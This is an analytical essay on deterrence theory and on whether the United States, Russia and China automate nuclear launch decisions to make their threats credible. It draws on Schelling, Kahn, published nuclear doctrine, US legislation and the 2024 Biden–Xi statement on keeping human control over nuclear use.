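# Do states automate weapons to make their threats credible? The evidence from the United States, Russia and China

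## How automation could make a threat credible, and what would count as evidence

Deterrence means trying to stop an adversary from doing something by threatening to punish it. It works only if the adversary believes the threat enough to hold back. A state that fires nuclear weapons at another nuclear power can expect the same in return, so the adversary may doubt that the state would carry out its threat. One remedy strategists have discussed since about 1960 is to take the decision away from people. If a machine will fire once certain conditions are met, and nobody can stop it, the threat no longer depends on whether a frightened leader would back down.

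The United States, Russia and China all have nuclear arsenals, and all three have automated parts of their armed forces. Armed forces automate for many reasons, so counting drones and early-warning computers would not show whether any of the three did so to make its threats more believable. Identifying evidence that would show this requires some theory.

### Why a target may doubt a threat

A threat is credible when its target believes that the threatener is likely enough to carry it out. The American economist Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, that nobody doubts federal troops would defend California, but that he has heard Frenchmen doubt that American missiles would strike Russia for the sake of France. He suggests, as a very tentative first approximation, that threats to defend the homeland are believable even when unstated, while threats on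 behalf of other places have to be made believable.

Announcing a threat does little to make it credible. States sometimes bluff, and they sometimes make sincere threats and then change their minds. The second possibility damages credibility most. A leader may intend to avenge an ally but, once the ally has been overrun, find that doing so would mean losing several cities and recovering nothing. The target can foresee this. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, recall that Charles de Gaulle raised this doubt when he asked whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris.

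Scholars disagree about whether nuclear threats can coerce other states. Schwartz and Horowitz contrast sceptics such as Sechser and Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence, with writers such as Kroenig, who think the threats can work. If the sceptics are right, a state with aims beyond its borders has the most to gain from making its threats more believable.

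### Giving up the freedom to back down

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, argues that a bargainer can gain by having fewer choices. He describes tactics that rest on a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000, and the seller knows both facts. If the buyer simply says he will go no higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees the contract must take the $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet is a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that removes or penalises the option of backing down.

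The bet can fail as a commitment in two ways, and both have nuclear counterparts. First, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, so the bet's strength depends on who can undo it. Second, both sides can commit themselves. If two people bargaining by post each sign a binding offer before the other's letter arrives, there is no sale.

Most military commitment devices contain no machinery. An army burns the bridge behind it. In Berlin, 7,000 American troops could not have held off the Soviet army; what they could do, Schelling wrote, was die, in a manner that guaranteed that the fighting would not stop there. Law can serve as well. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise against an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop as false. Some French commentators proposed legal arrangements to put France's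 nuclear force beyond civilian control. (Schelling thought that the purpose of the Norwegian rule was discipline and morale, with deterrence as a possible by-product. The same caution applies to machines: an arrangement that would work as a commitment device may owe its existence to something else.)

In the special case, a machine holds the decision. Schelling imagines a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and with a known probability the box starts total war. Its owner tells the Russians that it will run until they comply and that he cannot stop it. He doesn't have to persuade them that he would choose war, because the choice is no longer his. The odds have to be small, since the box may go off before the other side has time to give way. If the risk is 1% a week, the cumulative risk passes 9% in the tenth week. Schelling adds in a footnote that more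 automation may make the tactic less dangerous, because an adversary who faces a mechanism has less reason to stall and test the owner's nerve.

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described the better-known machine in 1960, in a passage that *Air Force Magazine* reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). For perhaps $10 billion, the United States would bury a device able to destroy all human life and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors across the country. The device would go off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil. Kahn then extended the idea to lesser offences. Washington would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union and tell Moscow that the computer would blow up the world at any violation. But Moscow would hurry to build a machine and publish a code of its own, and each code would presumably begin by forbidding the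 other side's machine.

Kahn, one of the theory's inventors, described the doomsday machine in order to reject it. A paper from the Hudson Institute, a policy research organisation, lists the six properties he wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident, and controllable. A doomsday machine easily meets the first two criteria but fails the last, because nobody can intervene once deterrence has broken down. Kahn expected most decision-makers to prefer a large risk of surprise attack, or even accommodation close to surrender, to such a machine, and he reported that nearly everyone he described it to found it unacceptable. He also thought that neither superpower would build one, since both had too much to lose from upsetting the existing order.

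Schwartz and Horowitz, who tested the idea on British legislators and citizens, make the modern case that automation can make a nuclear threat credible. A leader can raise the risk of nuclear use by delegating authority to officers, staking a reputation on a public threat, or putting forces on high alert, but in each case someone must still decide to fire. An automated launch system reduces the human role further, because a program doesn't account for the consequences of nuclear war unless its designers include them. Schwartz and Horowitz concede that people would still design the system, switch it on and perhaps be able to override it. This seems to weaken their case more than they allow. If the adversary suspects an override, it must again guess whether a leader would go through with the threat. Schelling saw this difficulty when he wrote that the Soviets would expect the Americans to think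 again and find a way to give them "one more chance".

### When a machine changes the outcome

A small example shows where automation would help and where it would be wasted. Suppose that an attacker gains 10 if it acts and goes unpunished, loses 100 if the threatener carries out the threat, and gets 0 if it stays put. Let *p* be the attacker's own estimate of the chance of punishment. The attack is then worth

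10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 10 − 110*p*

to the attacker, which drops below zero once *p* exceeds 10/110, or about 9%. The threat does not have to look certain, or even likely. One chance in ten is enough.

If an attacker considering a nuclear strike on the threatener's homeland puts the chance that the surviving leaders would strike back at 80%, the attack is worth −78 to it. A machine that raised that chance to 99% would lower the value to about −99, but the attacker would have been deterred anyway. A machine matters more when the threat is meant to protect an ally and the attacker puts the chance of punishment at only 5%. The attack is then worth +4.5 and goes ahead. If a machine raised the attacker's estimate to even 50%, the value would fall to −45 and the attacker would hold back. The same applies to a state that has seized a neighbour's land and threatens nuclear war against anyone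 who comes to help, because outsiders have good reason to doubt that threat.

These figures are invented, but whatever the figures, automation changes the attacker's choice only if the attacker puts the chance that a human would carry out the threat below the threshold and the chance that a machine would do so above it.

The chance of punishment needed to deter an attack is the gain from attacking divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from punishment. With a gain of 10, raising the loss from 100 to 1,000 lowers this threshold from about 9% to about 1%. Nuclear punishment is about as large as losses get, so an attacker may be deterred even if it thinks humans are unlikely to decide to retaliate. Fear of waiting raises the threshold. With the original loss of 100, an attacker that expects to lose 20 by waiting will attack unless it puts the chance of punishment above 30/110, about 27%.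 This is a problem for anyone who wants to build such a machine, because building it could create that fear. Kahn thought that many people would see its construction as the most provocative act short of an attack.

The claim that automation adds little in defence of the homeland has one important exception. The chance of punishment is the chance that somebody can still give the order and get it through, multiplied by the chance that this person is willing to. A decapitation strike, meant to kill or cut off the leaders who could order retaliation, lowers the first chance. If the attacker is 95% sure of the victim's will but thinks that an order has only an 8% chance of getting out, the product is 7.6%, which is below the threshold for deterrence. A machine could fix this by restoring the ability to retaliate, but Schelling's problem was the will to do so. The evidence is hard to interpret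 in large part because the same machine can raise either chance.

### Five arrangements that are easy to confuse

Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, communications, people and procedures through which a state orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. Writers often use "automated" to mean quite different things within this system.

| Arrangement | How it works | Who or what makes the last decision |
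|---|---|---|
| Automatic retaliation | A machine orders a strike once set conditions hold | The machine |
| Semi-automatic retaliation | Machines test the conditions and pass launch authority on | A person, who must still launch |
| Predelegation | Leaders give subordinate commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in advance | A human commander |
| Launch on warning | Sensors report incoming missiles, and the state fires before they land | A leader or commander, with minutes to think |
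| Weapons that steer themselves after launch | A person fires, and the weapon finds its own way or its own target | A person, as far as the launch goes |

Automatic retaliation is the only one of the five that takes the decision to launch away from people. Most accounts describe the Soviet Perimeter system as semi-automatic. Predelegation can still serve as a commitment device, with an officer taking the place of the machine. Schelling read proposals in the 1964 American presidential campaign to delegate nuclear authority as partly an attempt to substitute military boldness for civilian hesitancy, or to make it look that way to the enemy. Launch on warning gives people less time to think but leaves the decision with them. A missile that steers itself creates no commitment, since its owner remains free not to fire it.

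Much of the diplomacy on automated weapons concerns human control, the requirement that a person make the decision to use a weapon. States have not agreed on what this means in practice. A decision made by an officer with three minutes and one screen to work from would meet some interpretations of the requirement but not others.

### Other reasons to automate

The desire for assured retaliation, the ability to strike back after absorbing a first strike, is the rival motive that most resembles commitment. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that the more confident nuclear states are in this ability, the less likely they are to take dangerous risks with artificial intelligence in their nuclear forces. The article describes the evidence so far as slight, but its argument helps to tell the two motives apart.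 If states automate to secure retaliation, those with vulnerable forces or exposed leaders should automate first. If they automate to make doubtful threats believable, states with distant allies or territorial ambitions should feel the pressure to do so, however safe their missiles are.

Speed is another motive. A government may fear losing a war fought at machine speed before its leaders can reach a reasoned decision, and the same article suggests that this fear could push states towards launch on warning and predelegation. The best-known American proposal for an automated response system was also a response to time pressure. Lowther and McGiffin, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, argued in 2019 that stealthy and hypersonic weapons leave too few minutes to respond to a first strike. They wanted to ensure that the United States would be able to respond, not to make its commitment to respond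 more credible.

The motives for automating conventional weapons are more mundane. A drone that can complete its attack without a radio link is still useful when the enemy jams the link. A force with few operators and many drones needs drones that can operate with little supervision. Uncrewed craft can also stay out for weeks or months. These advantages don't depend on what the adversary believes about the owner's resolve.

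All these motives compete with leaders' general preference, as the article describes it, to avoid tying their hands so that they can control escalation. A commitment device requires them to give up that control.

### Four tests

For a weapon system to count as a commitment device of the automated kind, the evidence should show four things.

1. A machine makes the decision to use force. It is not enough that a machine gathers the data, carries the message or guides the missile.
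2. The state built the system, or at least configured it, to change what an adversary believes. Planning documents and designers' testimony are the best evidence. Timing can help too, for instance if a system appears soon after an adversary has openly doubted a threat.
3. The state told the adversary, in public or in private, and in enough detail for the adversary to understand what would set the system off.
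4. The arrangement is hard to reverse. A system that the leader can switch off in a crisis is like the bet that the third party will cancel for a small fee.

Reversibility is the hardest of these for outsiders to judge, and it comes in degrees. A state also has the most reason to deceive others about it, because it would ideally have a hidden off-switch that its adversary is sure does not exist.

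An episode from 1959 shows why the tests have to be applied together. Nikita Khrushchev warned Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow who by then held no government post, that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, they would burn, and Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". His colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. Harriman described the meeting in *Life* magazine, so the adversary certainly heard the threat, and its purpose was plain enough. But nothing in Schelling's account suggests that any mechanism existed to carry out the threat or that Khrushchev had bound himself to anything. It was declaratory policy, meaning what a state says about when and how it would use its weapons. Nothing matched it in the Soviet force posture, meaning how a state actually deploys, readies and commands those weapons. Schelling thought that a country spending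 $50 billion a year on defence ought to have a less idiosyncratic method.

### What silence shows

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but not yet announced it when an American general sends his bombers to attack. The machine deters nobody because the Americans do not know it exists. Schelling had made the same point about the house buyer, whose device is a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the seller can see and understand it.

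A state's silence about an automatic launch system is weak evidence that no such system exists, since states hide a great deal about their nuclear command. It is much stronger evidence that any system the state does have is not meant to make its threats credible, because a system cannot work as a commitment device while it stays secret. A secret system may still be useful to its owner, since leaders who trust it to retaliate after their deaths have less reason to fire early on a doubtful warning, even if the adversary does not know the system exists.

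The inference can fail in two ways. It depends on silence towards the adversary, and a government can warn an adversary privately, or let a foreign intelligence service find out, without leaving a public trace. A state may also build a weapon in secret and plan to announce it later, so it can intend the weapon to make a threat credible before the weapon has that effect. Either explanation needs positive evidence (such as a participant's memoir, a declassified cable or a record of the planned announcement), because otherwise every secret weapon would count as a commitment device.

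A state can easily announce a machine that it does not have. To be believed, it would have to show the adversary some of how the machine works, such as which sensors feed it and what sets it off, but an attacker could use those details to blind or fool the machine.

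## What each state's own nuclear doctrine says about machines

A government that wanted its adversaries to know about an automatic launch system could describe it in its published nuclear doctrine. The United States, Russia and China have all published texts on when they might use nuclear weapons and who commands them. None of the three claims in these texts to have handed the launch decision to a machine. The United States has written the most about what people must do before and after a launch order.

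### The American promise of 2022

The central American commitment is one sentence in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the public version of a classified study of nuclear strategy. *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals* (Kimball, 2022) reports that the Pentagon coordinated the study and President Biden approved it. The commitment is therefore executive policy that Congress did not vote on, and a later administration can replace it with its own review.

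The Pentagon wrote that "in all cases" the country would "maintain a human 'in the loop'". The sentence covers every action that is "critical to informing and executing" a decision by the president to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

The opening words allow no exception for a surprise attack or a decapitation strike, the two situations in which an automatic system would be most useful. The verb "maintain" implies that the Pentagon was describing an existing practice.

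The words "informing" and "executing" extend the promise to the work done before and after the president decides. Before the decision, sensors detect a launch, analysts judge whether it is real and advisers set out the options. Afterward, officers authenticate the order, pass it on and fire the missiles. Without those two words, the Pentagon could have kept its promise with the president as the only human involved, while one program produced the warning and another carried out the order.

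The sentence is best read as covering a machine that launches by itself after an attack has destroyed Washington. Read very literally, the phrase "decisions by the President" would leave out such a machine, since nobody would have decided to launch. That reading is strained, because elsewhere in the review the Pentagon describes nuclear use as following once the president concludes that it is necessary. But the sentence does leave room for predelegation, since an officer who acts on authority given in advance is also a human in the loop.

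The promise also covers decisions to "terminate" nuclear use, so a person must take part in ending it as well as starting it. Schelling's black box and Kahn's doomsday machine would work only if nobody could stop them. An American version of either machine would break this part of the promise, even if a president had chosen to switch it on.

The Pentagon did not list which actions are "critical" or define "in the loop". Suppose that software sorts satellite data, discards thousands of heat signals as harmless and shows an officer the three that look like missiles. The officer is in the loop for those three, but nobody has looked at the rest, and the Pentagon decides whether the sorting counts as an action critical to informing the president. The Pentagon also set no minimum for how much time the officer must have or how much of the underlying data the officer must see.

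The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* makes a related complaint about American assurances. It focuses on what the military calls "left of launch", the period before anyone fires. Systems that predict an enemy launch, or pick out enemy weapons to disable in advance, could push two states towards war even while a person still controlled every American missile. This is a serious objection to the promise as a safety measure. It matters less for commitment, because a leader who attacks in fear of what the software predicts is still free to hold back.

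### Where the Pentagon looks for credibility

The sentence comes at the end of a paragraph on accidental and unauthorised launch. Earlier in that paragraph, the Pentagon says the United States can launch its forces during a nuclear attack but "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response". American forces are meant to survive a first strike and retaliate afterwards. The Pentagon adds that in the most plausible scenarios there would be time for full deliberation.

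Forces that can survive an attack make it believable that the United States would retaliate for a strike on itself. They do much less to make its promise to defend allies believable, because de Gaulle's doubt that it would trade New York for Paris still applies. In the review, the Pentagon proposes giving the president more options, including a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, fighter aircraft that carry nuclear bombs, and a new cruise missile for bombers. It also wants closer consultation with allies and more visits by bombers and submarines to show resolve. These measures are meant to make it more believable that a president would choose to act, while leaving the president free not to.

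American declaratory policy is also deliberately vague. The United States would consider nuclear use only "in extreme circumstances", and sees a "narrow range of contingencies" in which its nuclear weapons might deter non-nuclear attacks. The Pentagon rejected both a pledge of no first use and a declaration that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack, though it kept the second as a goal. It wants the remaining uncertainty to complicate an adversary's planning. Kahn's machine, by contrast, would have needed a published list of offences precise enough for a computer to apply.

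The American threat to North Korea comes closest to sounding automatic. The Pentagon states that any North Korean nuclear attack on the United States or its allies will end the Kim regime, and that there is no scenario in which the regime could use nuclear weapons and survive. It doesn't say how the regime would end or whether the American response would be nuclear. The threat's certainty comes only from its wording, as it did when Khrushchev said his rockets would "fly automatically".

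The promise to keep a human in the loop appears to have been new. In the previous review, from 2018, the Pentagon planned better technology for warning and for presenting information to the president, but made no comparable general promise. Early readers paid little attention to the change. Kimball's analysis does not mention it, and neither does the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a short summary for legislators. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House under Biden, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that nuclear specialists asked why they needed to discuss artificial intelligence when they had more practical problems. It seems more likely that few officials were thinking about automation at all than that they had considered it as a way to strengthen American threats and rejected it.

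### American law

Congress put a version of the principle into law two years later. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the yearly law that sets American defence policy, contains a short provision on artificial intelligence and nuclear deterrence. The House passed the act by 281 votes to 140 and the Senate by 85 to 14, and Biden signed it on 23 December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*.

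Section 1638 of the U.S. Congress's *FY2025 NDAA* has two parts. In the first, Congress expresses the view that artificial intelligence could help protect early-warning networks and strategic communications, make planning more efficient and improve the computer models used to maintain the warhead stockpile. It also warns that these tools must not make the arsenal easier to compromise.

In the second part, Congress states as policy that the use of artificial intelligence "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three things that AI might compromise: the working of the weapons, the checks that confirm a message comes from the command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

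Although this is a statute, it is narrower than the Pentagon's sentence. It covers the execution of the president's decisions but not the information on which the president acts. It also covers only artificial intelligence, so it would not apply to a device that fired when readings from a few seismic and radiation sensors passed fixed thresholds, even though such a device would violate the principle Congress wanted to protect. The wording, "should not", is mild, and the section contains no prohibition, penalty or duty to report.

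Encode, an advocacy group that helped to draft the provision, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as the first American policy on artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control. That is true only of legislation, because the Pentagon's promise came earlier. Encode also says the provision allows the technology in early warning and ensures that people keep the final authorisation, but "ensures" is too strong for a statement of policy.

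Senator Ed Markey and three House members from both parties proposed an outright ban in 2023. The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted the idea in its draft of the act for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June 2026. The draft would prohibit the use of autonomy and artificial intelligence for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Most of the language on military artificial intelligence came from a bill by two senior Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made a week earlier, to ban the use of artificial intelligence to choose nuclear targets.

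The ban was still only a committee's proposal that summer. A motion to open debate in the Senate failed on 14 July, and the House passed its own version of the act on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Both chambers would have to agree on a final text before it could go to the president.

### The second Trump administration

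Unlike the 2024 statement of policy, the Pentagon's broader promise depends on who is president. There is only indirect evidence on whether the second Trump administration stands by that promise.

Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, has become more enthusiastic about artificial intelligence. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, collected its commanders' statements in a July speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). In October 2024, the commander at the time credited advanced artificial intelligence with giving "decision advantage" and improving deterrence. In March 2026 his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said artificial intelligence and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help to analyse and interpret vast streams of data. At a conference in Omaha that summer,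 Correll listed integrating artificial intelligence among the command's modernisation tasks, alongside renewing nuclear command and control, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*.

In these remarks, both commanders claimed better analysis, and neither said that a machine would decide anything. Two outside specialists, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, judged in an interview for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that artificial intelligence in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work, though they mention continuing work on the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. But the 2022 wording is vaguest about analysing data for the president's advisers, so the Pentagon could use artificial intelligence much more for that purpose without renouncing anything in it.

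The administration's general defence strategy did not settle the matter. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, criticised it in March 2026 as inadequate on the nuclear threat, according to Defense One's *National Defense Strategy ‘falls short’ on nuclear, space threat* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, was still overseeing work on a separate nuclear strategy that summer.

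Mediafax's *SUA dezvoltă o nouă strategie nucleară* relays an NBC News report, based on sources in the Pentagon and Congress, that Colby's draft strategy would put more weight on short-range nuclear weapons for a regional war with Russia or China. A Pentagon source told NBC that the United States needs credible nuclear options, and the department argues that the strategy would strengthen deterrence by widening the president's range of choices. Critics in Congress feared that it would make nuclear use seem less forbidding, or leave the forces less ready for a larger war. Colby is trying to make nuclear threats credible, which is also the purpose of a commitment device, but he would do it by giving the president smaller weapons to choose from rather than by removing the choice.

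The administration has sped up the adoption of artificial intelligence and begun to rewrite nuclear strategy, but none of these statements announces a change in who decides. If the new strategy leaves out the 2022 sentence on human control, the omission will be worth noticing, but it would not by itself show that the Pentagon had automated anything.

### Russia

Russia sets out its policy in a short document, the Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence. Vladimir Putin approved a public version by decree in June 2020 and a revised one in November 2024. The decrees give the text official force, but they bind the president very little, since he can issue another.

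The 2020 and 2024 versions of Russia's nuclear doctrine both leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president and list the conditions under which he might do so. The 2020 version gave four: reliable information that ballistic missiles were on their way to Russia or its allies, an attack on either with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, an attack on sites that Russia's nuclear forces need to respond, and a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the state. The 2024 version lowered the threshold for a conventional attack to a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity. It also explicitly extended protection to Belarus and added a mass attack across the border by aircraft, missiles or drones to the list.

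Under the document, these conditions make nuclear use possible, but the president decides whether to go ahead. A designer of an automatic system might well begin with such a list, because sensors can detect incoming missiles and damage to the command network. Neither version contains a claim of automatic retaliation, an American-style promise to keep a person in the loop, or any mention of the Soviet-built Perimeter system. Requiring the president to decide is a form of human control, but the texts do not rule out machines in the steps before and after that decision, and they do not explain what happens if the president is dead.

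The Basic Principles also contain a tension over credibility. One stated aim is to make an adversary understand that retaliation for aggression is inevitable, which is the purpose of a commitment device. Yet one of the listed principles is that an adversary should be unable to predict the scale, time and place of a Russian response. A machine with published triggers would reveal much of that in advance, while a human decision-maker can keep it uncertain.

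Whether Russia has a motive to automate depends on which threat its leaders worry about. In *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, Kaushal and Dolzikova (2025) write that Russia spent decades developing limited, "dosed" nuclear options, small enough for an opponent to believe that Russia would use them in a regional war. They argue that Moscow's longstanding fear of an American strike against its nuclear forces became much more acute after 2017, and that the declaratory policy of 2020 broke with the earlier approach. Limited use looks dangerous to a state that fears such a strike, because the other side may respond by trying to destroy the rest of its arsenal. They note that such states tend to adopt launch on warning.

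That would be a reason to automate for the sake of assured retaliation. The 2022 American review attributes a different motive to Russia's leaders, who it says treat nuclear weapons as a "shield behind which to wage unjustified aggression against their neighbors". A state with that aim should be interested in commitment devices. In its published doctrine, however, Russia has widened the conditions for nuclear use, which adds threats without making any of them harder to abandon.

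### China

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. According to its defence white papers, which are policy statements, not laws, the Central Military Commission directly commands its nuclear forces. The Communist Party controls the armed forces through this commission.

The pledge limits when China would use nuclear weapons, but not how a launch would be triggered. A machine designed to fire only after nuclear explosions on Chinese soil would be consistent with it, although a sensor error could make the machine fire first and break the pledge. Such a machine is harder to reconcile with central command, because the commission would be giving up control that the white papers assign to it. But central command only determines who is in charge, and those people could still approve an automatic system.

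China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first weakens its motive to automate weapons to make its threats credible. On paper, the pledge rules out the threats that are hardest to believe, such as a threat to use nuclear weapons first in a war over someone else's territory. China can still threaten to retaliate for a nuclear attack on it, but most adversaries would believe that threat even without automation.

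Chinese strategy seems to have accepted considerable doubt about whether China would retaliate. Kaushal and Dolzikova note that states that feel inferior usually lean towards launch on warning, but that China kept a retaliatory posture despite having far fewer weapons than the United States or Russia. It assumed that the possibility of a Chinese response would be enough to deter a first strike. The logic is the same as in the invented example, where a one-in-ten chance of punishment was enough. A government that thinks this way has little reason to adopt a machine that would raise the chance to nine in ten.

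Kaushal and Dolzikova add that the assumption may be changing. The Pentagon estimated in 2022 that China was likely to want at least 1,000 deliverable warheads by the end of the decade, and expected the larger arsenal to give China options such as nuclear coercion and limited first use. If China began to make such threats, it would face the same problem as the United States in convincing others that it meant them. However, the estimate concerns what China could do with its weapons, and a state that feared for its ability to retaliate would also build a larger arsenal.

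China submitted a position paper on military artificial intelligence to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons in December 2021, calling for human control of weapon systems. The paper dealt with military uses in general, not nuclear launch in particular. China made a commitment specific to nuclear weapons in November 2024, when it publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of them. Scharre and Depp call this agreement a "valuable first step".

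### The texts against the four tests

The table covers the three governments' published doctrine and law, not how their forces work in practice.

| Test | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine decides to use force | The 2022 review requires a person at every critical step around a presidential decision | The president decides | The Central Military Commission commands the nuclear forces |
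| The state built the system to change an adversary's beliefs | No such system; credibility rests on forces that survive attack and on a choice of weapons | No such system; credibility rests on stated conditions and on unpredictability | No such system; credibility rests on the possibility of retaliation |
| The adversary knows what would set it off | Deliberately vague about when the United States would use nuclear weapons | A list of conditions that permit use and do not require it | Only nuclear attack, with no mechanism described |
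| The arrangement is hard to reverse | People must also take part in decisions to stop | The president can decline to act | Nothing published removes the leaders' freedom to hold back |

### How much a costless promise proves

A government with a secret automatic system could easily publish the same promise as a government without one, and outsiders cannot inspect the software. The American promise is therefore weak evidence about how nuclear forces are controlled, and the Russian and Chinese statements about who commands them are weaker still.

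A public promise of human control, like silence, is better evidence about the purpose of an automatic system than about whether one exists, because the promise would make an adversary less likely to believe in any such system. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an 80% chance that a state has no automatic system, a 10% chance that it has a secret one meant to guarantee retaliation, and a 10% chance that it has one meant as a commitment device. Suppose also that the state would publish the promise with a probability of 90% in either of the first two cases, but only 5% in the third. Once the promise appears, the probability of a commitment device falls from 10% to less than 1%, and the probability of a secret retaliation system rises slightly, to 11%.

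These numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the 5%. A government might promise human control to reassure its public and its allies while privately telling an adversary something else. If that were common enough to raise the 5% to 50%, the probability of a commitment device would fall only to about 6%. The inference is strongest for the United States, which has explicitly promised human involvement. Russia and China have named the people in charge, but a state could do that and still hint that a machine backs them up.

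A promise would be stronger evidence if it were harder to break. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Safeguards that another state could check would be better evidence than any wording. The Senate committee's ban would make the promise a little harder to break even without inspection. A president who wanted an automatic system would have to ask Congress to change the law, which the adversary would see, or build the system in secret and lose its value as a threat.

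## Joint statements, votes and texts that states declined

A government chooses every word of its own doctrine, but when it negotiates with a rival, it has to settle for words that both can accept. What it rejects may show what it wants to protect. A joint statement also reaches the audience that a threat would have to convince. When the United States publicly promised human control in 2022, it could still have been hinting at something else to Moscow or Beijing. That is harder to do when an American president makes the promise to China's leader in person.

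*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have made no formal commitment to renounce one. If disavowal is that easy, a government that declines to join in may want to keep automatic retaliation possible, or it may dislike limits that are vague and that nobody can check.

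### Woodside, Geneva and Seoul

American policy specialists had wanted a pledge for years before there was one. In November 2023, shortly before Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, the *South China Morning Post* reported that they would promise to keep artificial intelligence out of nuclear command and control, autonomous drones and other weapons. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023) relayed the report but included some doubts. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment had heard that the United States had approached China several times about talks on military artificial intelligence and had "gotten burned". American diplomats felt that China was not engaging seriously.

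Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution thought an agreement on nuclear systems was more likely than one on drones, because both countries already had autonomous drones and he doubted that they would back off. If he was right about how states choose, they are most willing to give up weapons they neither have nor want. Signing a nuclear pledge would then be mild evidence that neither government was planning an automatic launch system, and the pledge would change very little.

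The Woodside meeting produced an agreement to work together on the risks of artificial intelligence, but no pledge on nuclear weapons. The two governments held their first formal talks on the technology in Geneva in May 2024. Observers did not believe the talks had touched on nuclear decisions, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Official talks on nuclear arms had resumed briefly in November 2023 and then stalled. In May 2024, Washington also publicly asked China and Russia to match its own promise of human control.

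China then seems to have turned down a text from a summit on military artificial intelligence in Seoul. The evidence is a question that a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, in November 2024. The reporter said that China had refused a few months earlier to sign a deal from Seoul that ruled out artificial intelligence in nuclear launches, and asked whether Beijing's position had changed. In the White House transcript, Sullivan did not dispute or explain the premise. He said he could not speak to China's decision-making and that the reporter would have to ask Beijing. The reporter's summary is thin evidence of what China objected to, but if it is roughly right, China declined a text with many signatories and accepted a similar idea from the United States within months.

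### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. The White House reported in its summary that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. Asia Financial reported that the official Chinese summary repeated the point. This matters because either government could have left the statement out and later denied making it.

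Sullivan said little about the negotiation. A reporter suggested that the two sides had obviously worked the sentence out beforehand and asked whether China had changed its position. Sullivan answered that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and now there was, and left the reporter to "fill in the gaps". He was franker about the purpose, saying he did not believe there was an imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to artificial intelligence. He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced artificial intelligence could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces". He called human control a straightforward proposition and a good place to start.

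The sentence was therefore a first step between two governments that had made almost no progress together on nuclear weapons. Nothing in Sullivan's account suggests that American officials had detected a Chinese plan for automatic retaliation and negotiated an end to it, or that either side gave up anything it wanted.

The verb "maintain" in the statement, as in the American review of 2022, implies that people already have control. The phrase "affirmed the need" is weaker than a commitment, since a leader can affirm a need and later fail to meet it. The sentence doesn't mention artificial intelligence, although the White House placed it in a paragraph on that subject and Sullivan described it as a statement about artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine. As worded, it applies to any machine, so it is broader than the policy that Congress adopted a month later, which covers only artificial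 intelligence.

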